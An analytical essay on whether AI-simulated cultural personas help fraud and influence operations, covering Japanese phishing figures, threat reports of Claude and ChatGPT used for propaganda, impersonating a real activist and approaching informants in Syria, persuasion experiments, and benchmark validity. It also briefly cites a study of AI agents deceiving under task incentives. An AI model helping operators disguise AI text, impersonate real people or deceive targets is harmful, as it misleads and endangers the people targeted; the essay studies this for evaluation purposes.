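If language and culture used to keep foreign criminals out, fraud should have grown fastest where the language is hardest for them. Japan is the usual example. A Google speaker quoted by Nikkei Asia said Japanese had been a barrier to international criminals until AI removed it. The security company Proofpoint analysed 240 million scam emails from May 2025 and found that 81.4% targeted Japanese speakers, according to The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May* (2025). Proofpoint also credits generative AI with breaking the language barrier, though companies that sell protection have an interest in saying so.

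Longer records don't fit this explanation very well. *フィッシング詐欺の現状と対策* (加藤 [Kato], 2026), a talk on the state of phishing in Japan, gives the number of reports the country's Council of Anti-Phishing received each year.

| Year | Phishing reports in Japan |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 55,787 |
| 2020 | 224,676 |
| 2021 | 526,504 |
| 2022 | 968,832 |
| 2023 | 1,196,390 |
| 2024 | 1,718,036 |
| 2025 | 2,454,297 |

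OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Reports rose 17-fold in the three years up to 2022 and 2.5-fold in the three years after. The later rise was larger in absolute terms, and AI may have contributed to it, but most of the proportional growth came before criminals had easy access to a chatbot that writes good Japanese.

The number of reports then fell by 145,254 between January and February 2026, to 57,096, according to Canon ITS's monthly malware report, *2026年3月 マルウェア検出状況* (2026). Models had not become worse at Japanese, and Kato attributes the drop to the disabling of malicious proxies and botnets, the networks of hijacked devices that criminals used to send the emails.

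Phishing reports climbed back to about 126,000 by May, then fell to 72,370 in June. The June figure comes from emailexpert's *Japan’s anti-phishing council ties June surge to hijacked ISP mailboxes* (2026), which also describes a wave of phishing sent from real Japanese email accounts that criminals had hijacked. Those emails passed the usual authentication checks because they came from the accounts they claimed to come from. The number of reports therefore seems to depend heavily on who can get emails delivered.

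Many of the emails require little cultural skill. Kato describes campaigns that reuse one text and change only the company's name. Duncan (2026), an American security blogger, describes similarly formulaic emails in *Japanese-Language Phishing Emails*. They kept arriving at his blog's addresses even though he isn't Japanese, and his spam filters caught them easily.

Losses are a better measure of harm than reports. Theft through online banking jumped from 1.5 billion yen in 2022 to 8.7 billion in 2023. Kato attributes this growth to criminals learning to steal one-time passwords and use them on the real bank's website within moments, although it might at first seem to be due to AI. MLex's *Japan ransomware cases, internet-enabled fraud losses hit records* (2026) reports that losses from internet-enabled fraud, a broader category, rose 45% to 176 billion yen in the first half of 2026, even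 though the phishing count had fallen sharply in February.

Kato reports that since autumn 2024, more criminals have been phoning companies while posing as bank staff, then talking an employee through a fake banking site. This scam requires fluency, because the caller has to sound like a Japanese banker for several minutes. It is unclear from the figures whether the callers use AI or are Japanese.

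To separate AI's effect from other causes, researchers would need to compare fraud in Japanese with fraud in a language that was never a barrier, such as English, before and after good models appeared. The Japanese figures alone are at most compatible with AI having made fraud in Japanese easier.

### Is culture the bottleneck?

Large criminal gangs probably don't need models to simulate cultural personas, because they can get people who speak the right language, often by force, and give them scripts that require little skill. In 2024 and 2025, insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to full automation, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model's output. By April 2026, the dating-app studio evidently found it worthwhile to run most of its conversations on Claude, so automation may already be worth the cost for some operators. If so, the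 change came from price and volume, which cultural benchmarks don't measure.

Even a perfect persona does not meet all of a fraudster's needs. The dating-app studio also had to hide parts of its apps from app-store reviewers, find a way to collect payments and hire people for video calls. The romance-scam gangs used face-swapping software or human stand-ins for calls, and left the final extraction of money to their most skilled staff because a mistake at that stage could waste weeks of work. A model that answers questions more like an American would not have solved any of these problems.

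A lack of fluency probably limits fraudsters who don't know the language and have no one to hire who does. The North Korean workers come closest to this, since they had to sound normal to colleagues every day for months and couldn't have a stranger take over the conversation. The users of the Telegram bot may be another example. But much of what both groups wanted was good English or Japanese, which any capable model provides and a translation program had already partly provided. The picnic question is one of the few documented requests in which a criminal needed the culture explained as well as the words.

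## What do local-seeming personas add to influence operations?

A language model can help a propagandist produce more posts, make them sound local, or make them more persuasive. Cultural persona simulation mainly affects how local they sound. In the influence operations that AI companies have exposed so far, sounding local usually mattered less than having a radio station, a news outlet or somebody else's contacts to spread the message.

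Operators want to sound local, or at least not foreign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The operators asked ChatGPT to remove anything from their texts that might show a Russian had written them. Language barriers used to give foreign operations away, as Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) points out, and generative AI helps overcome them.

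But a post that sounds local still needs readers. In an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2024), Ben Nimmo, then an investigator at OpenAI, said that distribution is the operators' main challenge and that AI doesn't help them overcome it.

### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo had earlier devised the Breakout Scale, which investigators use to grade how far an operation spreads. It has six categories.

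| Category | How far the content gets |
|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform |
| Two | It reaches several communities or several platforms, but not both |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mass media outside social media carry it |
| Five | Politicians or celebrities amplify it |
| Six | It prompts a change in policy or a call for violence |

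The scale measures spread and doesn't measure belief. A false story that a newspaper prints and nobody believes would still count as Category Four.

None of the five operations that OpenAI exposed in May 2024 scored above Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine operations that used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It rates one operation at One, three at Two, three at Three and one at Four, and leaves the ninth unrated. Anthropic's bans may have lowered these ratings, because the company often bans an operation's accounts before the operation has built an audience.

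### A radio station, 70 websites and 50 tweets

The Category Four operation ran through Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the Central African Republic. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, used Claude to turn topics and talking points into scripts and posts that favoured Russia and attacked France. Most of the content looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. The operator exported posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels to copy their style and told Claude to avoid formatting typical of AI-generated text.

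The operator made some effort to sound local, but the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the station in 2017, years before chatbots could write scripts for it. The operator also got airtime on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for journalists. Much of Claude's work was administrative. It drafted contracts that required staff to be loyal to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and it scored their articles to recommend whom to keep and whom to fire.

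An operation that already controls a radio station reaches Category Four with its first broadcast, so the rating reflects control of the station more than the quality of the scripts. It doesn't measure whether listeners would have noticed a clumsier script.

LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, ran about 70 invented news sites that posed as independent local newsrooms, each with made-up journalists and a matching account on X. Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote others from real news, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. More than 250 fake accounts commented on them, but few real people seem to have done so. Anthropic rates the operation as Category Two.

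The network had volume and a fair amount of local adaptation, but neither brought it an audience. Unlike the dating-app studio, whose users came looking for conversation, LKM had to attract readers to unknown sites. So few locals read its articles that we can't tell from this whether they sounded local. The network was exposed by the timing of its articles, which better local slang wouldn't have hidden. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

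The operator in Kenya probably didn't need a simulated Kenyan. Anthropic believes the campaign was local and run by one person, who had Claude write political tweets in batches of exactly 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous grassroots comments. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others said the opposition coalition was breaking apart. The operator had already chosen the messages and hashtags, and used the same template to advertise shops.

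The tweets never spread beyond a network of fake accounts and local influencers on one platform, so the operation is a Category One. Claude mainly saved someone the work of writing 50 versions of the same compliment. The models' tendency to flatten differences of opinion wouldn't have been a problem for this operator, who wanted all 50 tweets to agree.

### The cloned activist

The fourth case, which Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, is harder to dismiss. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to copy his writing style, told it in Persian that it was now that person, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not know they weren't talking to him. The impersonating accounts also sent an invented breaking-news headline to more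 than 30 people at once.

The clone's voice came from one man's own posts, not from any skill at simulating a typical Iranian activist. It also reached people who knew him and were already willing to talk to him. Anthropic doesn't report how many of them grew suspicious, so the case shows that operators can run such a clone but not how convincing it is. Tests with friends as judges suggest that the contacts who wrote to him most often would have been the hardest to fool.

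The operators analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. The case is serious because those people may have told a machine what they think of their government, and a leak of their profiles would endanger them even if the operation had reached nobody else. Anthropic rates the whole operation as Category Two because most of its content went out through the movement's own media and amplifier accounts, so the rating does not reflect this danger.

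### Getting past an editor

The strongest evidence that a convincing voice can help content get distributed comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors. Most of the articles were about the war between the United States and Iran. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes the invented journalists as Western.

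About a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The same operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes or replies. They used the same tool for both, but had much more success when other people's publications carried their work.

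The quality of the writing probably helped the operators get their articles published. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, says in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that AI gave them language that "looked and felt and read authentic". He thinks an Iranian operation would have struggled a lot more with this a few years ago. An editor who receives a pitch from a stranger has little to judge except the pitch and the article, so a good enough voice can sometimes get an operation the distribution it lacks.

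This was a professional persona more than a national one. The operators had to sound like people who write about foreign affairs for a living, so a benchmark that grades professional writing is likely to be more relevant to this case than one based on opinion surveys.

The 100 articles are limited evidence of what the personas added. One persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before publication, so appearing there doesn't show that the persona was convincing. The Middle East Monitor is a better example, since NBC News counted at least 21 articles there by four of the fake authors, as NPR reports. But *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the planted stories drew few comments or reactions. A freelancer who wrote good English could also have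 produced them without a model.

### Hiring locals instead of simulating them

The Russian operation in the same report spread further with less simulation. It ran the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America with an invented leader, Mia Clark. The centre recruited real people in the region, who did research and interviewed experts. OpenAI found no sign that they knew they were working for Russians. These recruits seem to have produced most of the centre's original content, so the operators got authentic local voices by paying local people.

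The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, but also for fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio clips. In one clip, released during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to issue a denial.

Johnson reports that OpenAI rated the Iranian operation a Four and the Russian one a Five. OpenAI had not previously reported operations with such a high impact. The Russian operation's widest success began in Peru. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish outlet then picked up the story, and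 a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's professed supporters from entering Poland.

The operators may have overstated their effect, because they also took credit in their reports for events they hadn't caused. But if their account of the Peruvian school is accurate, one false message to the right reader did more than thousands of articles on LKM's websites. The message had to sound like a Peruvian education office, which is a kind of professional voice, and the operators may well have had help from someone who knew how such offices write.

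The International Burke Institute also preferred using real people's names and work to simulating people. OpenAI examined 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of genuine academic papers. Fortune (2026) found that the site listed experts who had died before the institute existed, as well as a living author who didn't know it was using her name. Copying real scholars' names and papers is an easier way to look like a community of scholars than simulating one.

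Judging by OpenAI's account, better models explain only part of the rise from Twos in 2024 to a Four and a Five in 2026. OpenAI observed that both 2026 operations closely resembled complex operations from before the AI age, with AI making some of the work easier. It also credited AI with adding scale, efficiency, linguistic fluency and editorial ability, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI*. Fluency and editorial ability probably mattered more to the Iranians, who had to impress editors, than to the Russians, whose staff in Latin America already spoke the language.

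### Do tailoring and identity change minds?

Brookings suggested in an early list of risks that language models could make propaganda more persuasive by personalising it. Later experiments support this only weakly.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated a topic online with either another person or GPT-4, a 2023 model. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political leaning. The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher (confidence interval 26% to 161%) when the opponent was GPT-4 with these facts than when it was a person without them. If 40 in 100 people would have moved towards the human opponent, about 55 would have moved towards the model.

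The 81% figure doesn't measure the effect of tailoring alone, because it compares GPT-4 using personal facts with people arguing without them. GPT-4 without those facts wasn't reliably better than a person, which suggests that the facts helped, but the wide interval leaves the size of the benefit very uncertain.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 707 political issues and 19 models, the newest from early 2025. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point on a 100-point scale of agreement, and the study's size makes it the better guide to the effect of tailoring. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. These methods worked largely by having the models make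 more factual claims, but they also made the claims less accurate. Propagandists who want to change minds would apparently gain more from a model that makes many factual claims than from one that tailors its arguments to each person.

Giving a message a local author is different from tailoring it to the reader. The closest experiment on the effect of an author's claimed identity is *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), by Gallegos and colleagues. They showed 1,601 Americans a message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. A model wrote every message, but some readers were told the author was an AI, others were told it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to that effect, even though nearly everyone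 believed them.

If people respond to an argument in much the same way whether a machine or an expert wrote it, a local persona may not make the argument much more persuasive. But the experiment didn't include labels such as "a neighbour" or "the Russian government", and the government label might well have mattered. It also paid people to read the message, whereas people on social media decide what to read partly by who seems to have written it. A local persona could therefore help a message get read without making it more convincing. A field experiment on Reddit, in which AI accounts claimed invented identities, came closer to ordinary social media use.

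Language models can persuade people. In *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026), the psychologist David Rand discusses research in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences between candidates. There is much less evidence that the persuasion depends on who the model pretends to be.

### What reach leaves out

The simplest reading of these cases is that local-seeming personas have added little to mass propaganda. Anthropic found that most of the content in its nine cases drew little or no authentic engagement, and that the widest genuine reach came where state media distributed the content. DiResta (2026) takes a similar position on the field as a whole in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, which holds that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that whether those campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question.

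That reading is probably right about propaganda that aims to change many people's opinions, but some propaganda has other aims. Linvill and Patrick Warren, also at Clemson, tracked invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, through social media and into Google searches. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) introduce the study in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* by observing that Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about, and rarely what they believe. An operation like that can succeed without convincing anyone, and it doesn't need a very deep persona because it relies on the story.

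False stories can also spread in ways that post and view counts miss. In October 2026, a fake video accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the video's falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who got the story from a chatbot would never have seen the account that posted it, so it wouldn't matter whether that account seemed Texan.

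Fabricated consensus is a more direct worry about local personas. If a thousand fake neighbours seem to agree, real people may misjudge what their community thinks, and if they later learn that the neighbours were fake, they may stop trusting the real ones. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, consider how this could happen in Mali and Ethiopia, where conflict and weak institutions may make people more vulnerable. They also note that models have had less training data in African languages, which may limit both propagandists and the people trying to detect them. They describe a near-future scenario and did not measure any loss of trust. As of October 2026, they saw no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms of AI agents were running influence operations at scale.

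In September, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that hundreds of agents built on open Chinese models had opened fake accounts and posted from them with minimal human help. These early campaigns were crude. But Two Six Technologies, a company that sells analysis of this kind, found that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X had started to behave more like people between 2024 and 2026, rather than simply flooding the site. If platforms get better at catching accounts that post mechanically, believable personas could become more valuable.

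Audience size is the wrong measure of an operation that has only a few targets. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage a single influencer to criticise the United States. The influencer already had an audience, so the personas needed to convince only one person. In another case, an operator whom Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights group and wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council as independent witnesses. In its overview, Anthropic says that ghost-written testimony was heard at a live session, but in its account of the case it says it can't confirm that the testimony reached its audience. If it did, the operation could have had more influence by reaching a few dozen diplomats than by getting a million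 views.

The clearest example of a model supplying a local voice comes from an intelligence operation rather than propaganda. An operator aligned with the Chinese government, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to approach people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units and offer to pay them for information. Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect and translated the replies in real time. It also played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the messages' dialect, military vocabulary and fit with the target's psychology. Claude probably helped this operator a great deal, since someone with no Arabic could hardly have held those conversations alone or judged whether the messages sounded right. The benefit to China as a whole may be small, because a state security service could have hired an Arabic speaker.

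## Do higher cultural benchmark scores predict better impersonation?

The operator who used Claude to write to people in Syria presumably wanted the model that could best pass as an Arabic speaker. It's unclear whether a cultural benchmark would have identified that model, because no published study seems to have scored the same models on both a cultural benchmark and a test of whether they can pass as members of a group. Scores on the two probably rise together, mostly because stronger models do better at almost everything. Among equally strong models, the link is probably weak for benchmarks that test facts, advice and survey answers, and stronger for those that reward talking like a member of the group.

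### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Whether a score predicts impersonation is a question of construct validity. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as mathematical ability. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the ability itself.

*Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (2026) collects definitions from research on how people communicate across cultures. One is cultural intelligence, the capability to function effectively in culturally diverse settings, which doesn't require passing as a member of another culture. Even if a test is a valid measure of cultural competence, an evaluator who treats its score as a warning about impersonation needs separate evidence that the score predicts impersonation.

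Convergent evidence would show that models with higher cultural scores also succeed at impersonation more often, and discriminant evidence would show that the difference is larger than their general ability would predict. Benchmark builders often collect neither. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 53.4% had some evidence of construct validity. Only 35.2% were compared with other benchmarks of similar qualities, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

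### Stronger models do better at most things

Convergent evidence, such as a correlation between cultural benchmark scores and impersonation scores, would be easy to get but weak on its own. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) describes a general capability measure that correlates with release date at 0.88 across 757 models, and adds that almost any competent measure of capability would pass such checks. If each new generation of models did better on both a quiz on Kenyan customs and a test of passing as Kenyan, the scores would correlate even if the two tests shared no skill beyond general ability.

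The method for checking AI benchmarks against general ability goes back to *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), although psychologists have used similar checks on their own tests since the 1950s. "Safetywashing" means presenting a gain in general ability as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues took 26 chat models, such as Llama 3 70B, and their scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. They standardised the scores and found the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This combination, called the first principal component, captured about 71% of the variation. A model's capability score is its value on that component,

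w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂,

where z₁ is the model's standardised score on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. They then correlated the capability scores with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Here are some of the results.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
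| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −0.50 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general ability, so a developer could raise those scores just by training a bigger model. By comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82.

Correlation with general capability doesn't make a dangerous skill harmless. Ren and colleagues also used a benchmark of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and more capable models scored higher on it (a correlation of 0.875). If a cultural benchmark mostly tracked general ability, stronger models could still be better impostors, but an evaluator would learn little from the benchmark beyond what a general index already shows.

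Later work mostly supports a general factor, a single underlying quantity that explains much of the difference between models across many tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used leaderboard scores from July 2026 and found that the leading factor explained 74.5% of the variation shared by twelve benchmarks. Release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor.

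Zhu also tested whether benchmarks of paid professional work measure a distinct ability. They didn't form a separate factor under the rule he had set in advance. But three factors drawn from a model's other benchmark scores predicted its score on a professional benchmark slightly better than a single average did, explaining 81% of the variation rather than 77%. A general index can therefore miss useful information even when it explains most of the variation in scores. None of the twelve benchmarks tested cultural skill.

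The general factor may also be weakening. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived. The later figure comes from four models, so it is weak evidence at most.

The ability to simulate groups appears to be very strongly linked to general ability. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of human answers, including GlobalOpinionQA, and scored models on predicting how groups had responded. The scores correlated at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning. The comparison covered only eight models, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.99. Even so, a benchmark of simulated survey answers may add little information beyond a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

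### How much is left?

Partial correlation estimates how closely two scores move together among models of equal general ability. If C is the cultural score, P is the passing rate and G is general ability, the partial correlation is

[r(C,P) − r(C,G) × r(P,G)] / √([1 − r(C,G)²] × [1 − r(P,G)²]).

Suppose that culture and passing correlate at 0.70, and that each correlates with general ability at 0.80. (These figures are invented.) General ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 between culture and passing, so the remaining correlation is

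(0.70 − 0.64) / 0.36 ≈ 0.17.

Among equally able models, the cultural score would account for only about 3% of the differences in passing, since 0.17 squared is about 0.03. A correlation of 0.70 would therefore be weaker evidence than it looks that the benchmark measures an impostor's skill.

The answer depends heavily on how closely passing follows general ability, as these invented cases show.

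| Culture and passing | Culture and ability | Passing and ability | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

A remainder as small as 0.17 might not be real. If 10% of the variation in the ability measure were noise, the calculation would remove too little of ability's effect, and a true remainder of zero would show up as about 0.15. Sampling error is also large, since with 30 models the 95% confidence interval around 0.17 would run from about −0.21 to 0.50. The real uncertainty would be greater because the formula treats models as independent, but as Krakauer notes, developers build each model to improve on its predecessors and train them on overlapping data.

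Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) did this kind of analysis for creativity in *AGC-Bench*. They combined 67 creativity datasets into one score and tested whether it predicted how well a model's ratings of creative work agreed with people's ratings. Across 74 models the correlation was 0.66, and it fell to 0.34 after they controlled for reasoning and knowledge. So a benchmark can predict a specific outcome it doesn't measure, even though general ability explains much of the raw correlation. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for cultural benchmark scores and successful impersonation.

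### Does passing follow general ability?

Several studies suggest that sounding human depends less on general ability than exam scores do. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had nine open models imitate real users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, and trained a classifier to spot the imitations. Llama 3.1 70B was no more human-like than models about a tenth of its size. Models that developers had tuned to follow instructions, which usually makes them more useful, did worse than the untuned versions. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also reports that size didn't determine how human-like seven open models were across different kinds of text.

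Neither study used human judges, and most of the models were small. But better reasoning doesn't reliably improve role-playing either. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) covers 24 models and six role-play benchmarks, and reports that models built for reasoning were poorly suited to the task. Their careful, complete answers may be part of the problem, since the persona that worked for GPT-4.5 in Jones and Bergen's tests wrote short messages and didn't know much.

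Passing as human may not be a single skill. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a spoken Turing test in which people judged the same nine chat systems in English and Chinese. Kimi-K1.5 had the highest pass rate in English (31%) but passed only 11% of the time in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 23% of the time in English and never in Chinese. The rank correlation between the two languages works out to 0.05, so success in one barely predicted success in the other. Synthetic voices probably explain much of this, and nine systems is a very small sample. Results might differ for written messages.

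If passing is only weakly correlated with general ability, the second and third rows in the table of invented cases are closer to the truth than the first. A cultural benchmark could then add a lot of information or none, depending on a correlation that nobody has measured.

Other studies of deception don't fill the gap. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) compares eight models as scammers in 18,648 simulated conversations in Chinese and English, but the victims are also models. *DecepEval* (2026) tests how often AI agents deceive when something in the task encourages it. At similar levels of coding ability, Claude models deceived more often than GPT models, but the test doesn't measure how believable the agents were.

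### Which abilities should predict passing?

Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would track general ability, so the predictions in this part need testing.

Knowing facts about a culture should help a model pass as a member of it, but only up to a point. A persona who gets a major Kenyan holiday wrong will look suspicious, but one who knows 600 proverbs is hardly more believable than one who knows 60. Knowledge tests might predict impersonation better for smaller cultures, which a generally strong model can still know little about. They might also predict it better for local personas, since the best judges in the American county asked about little-known places.

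Skill at adapting advice to a user's customs should be the weakest predictor of whether a model can pass as a member of a culture, because a model can adapt its advice while openly being an AI. *CCBENCH* rewards attention to hints, which might help a scammer win someone's trust, but a foreigner can be attentive too, so a high score may not mean that a model can pass as a local.

Skill at answering surveys as a nation would is also a doubtful predictor of successful impersonation. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) distinguish a reply that looks plausible from one that matches what the real user wrote. An impostor needs plausible replies, but survey benchmarks score something closer to matching. The two goals can even conflict, since Pagan and colleagues found that choosing the least detectable replies made them less similar in meaning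 to the real ones.

Benchmarks that reward slang, personal memories and never breaking character should best predict how well a model passes as a member of a culture, because they partly measure that ability. They still wouldn't predict how well a model fools a particular person's friends, which depends on data about that person.

### Prediction without improvement

A test score can predict which models are more capable of misuse even if training a model to score higher doesn't make it more dangerous. Among children, shoe size predicts reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better, but bigger shoes don't help a child read. Similarly, a quiz on Kenyan holidays might predict which models can pass as Kenyan because recent models do better at both. Training a model on the quiz would then raise its score without making its emails more convincing.

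Impersonation can also improve without any change to the model. A persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success rate against human judges. A low cultural score therefore doesn't show that a model is safe from misuse, because the person misusing it can choose the prompt.

A cultural score could still be a convenient warning sign even if cultural competence doesn't cause better impersonation. But if general ability explains nearly all of the link between the two, an evaluator could use an existing index of general ability instead. Correlations across models can't show whether improving a model's cultural competence will make it a better impostor, because that requires an experiment that changes the model.

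### A study that could answer the question

According to Zhu, anyone who introduces a benchmark should test whether it adds something to the existing ones, and a test of a new construct needs an external criterion. Here, the criterion would be the judgements of real people who talk to the models. A reasonable study would have the following parts.

| Part | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Models | At least 30, from several developers, mostly released within six months of each other |
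| Cultures | Four, ranging from heavily to thinly documented ones |
| Cultural tests | Separate scores for knowing, adapting and answering |
| Passing test | Five-minute text conversations in which judges decide whether their partner belongs to the group |
| Judges | Members of each group, and outsiders who deal with it at work |
| Human comparison | Real members, and outsiders pretending to belong |
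| Controls | General ability, release date, fluency in the language, and refusals |

Choosing models released within a short period would limit the effect of release date. To measure general ability, the researchers could use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale based on many benchmarks. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a forecasting benchmark from November, reports its correlation with that index for 24 models. The researchers would also need to count refusals separately, so that a model that declines to claim it's human isn't scored as unable to impersonate one.

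The judges should be people. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compares model judges with members of five African communities, who rated AI-generated stories about their cultures. The models' ratings correlated with those of Luo representatives at 0.82 to 0.89, but not reliably with those of AmaXhosa representatives. Models also struggle to identify who is speaking. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, picked the human conversation 78% of the time. In *PersonaEval* (2025), the best model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified which character was speaking 69% of the time, well below human performance.

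The study would be expensive because it needs many human judges. Estimating each passing rate with a standard error of about five percentage points takes 100 conversations, so testing 30 models on four cultures would take 12,000. If each judge held ten conversations, the study would need 1,200 judges. Thirty models would still be too few to detect a remaining correlation of 0.17, but they would probably be enough to detect one of 0.5 or more, which would matter much more to an evaluator.

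Comparing models across several cultures also largely controls for general ability, because each model has the same general ability in every culture. Suppose one model scores 80 on both Kenyan and Finnish culture, and another scores 70 on Kenyan and 90 on Finnish. If culture-specific skill matters, the first should have a relative advantage at passing as Kenyan and the second at passing as Finnish.

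The last part should be an experiment on a single open model. Researchers would train one copy on cultural questions, a second on conversations among members of the group, and a third on the same amount of unrelated text. The same judges would talk to all three. If the first copy passed as a group member no more often than the third, training on the questions probably wouldn't create better impostors, even if benchmark scores predicted passing across different models. The researchers wouldn't need to release the trained copies.

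A simpler version would change only the prompt. Beaty and colleagues found that telling models to be creative raised their creativity scores about four times as much as turning on their reasoning did. Someone could compare the effects of adding cultural facts to a prompt and asking for short, casual messages. If the casual style accounted for most of the improvement in impersonation, that would be further evidence that cultural knowledge isn't what impostors lack.

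### When a benchmark becomes a training target

A benchmark can eventually change models because developers train them to do well on it. Ren and colleagues describe a benchmark as an implicit competition that directs effort and money. The danger depends on what the benchmark rewards. Training on national surveys made the personas in Zhang and colleagues' study more alike across countries, which wouldn't help many people impersonate others, but training on conversation could be more worrying.

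In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to simulate people, using 21.4 million interactions such as online discussions and film dialogue. They then trained it on the kinds of task in their test suite, using the benchmarks' own training questions where these existed. The finished model came first or tied for first on 8 of 23 tasks, more than any single leading commercial model. It also wrote more like a person, with shorter sentences and fewer phrases typical of an AI assistant. On a separate test of simulating customers, its reactions scored 93.2, compared with 93.5 for real users.

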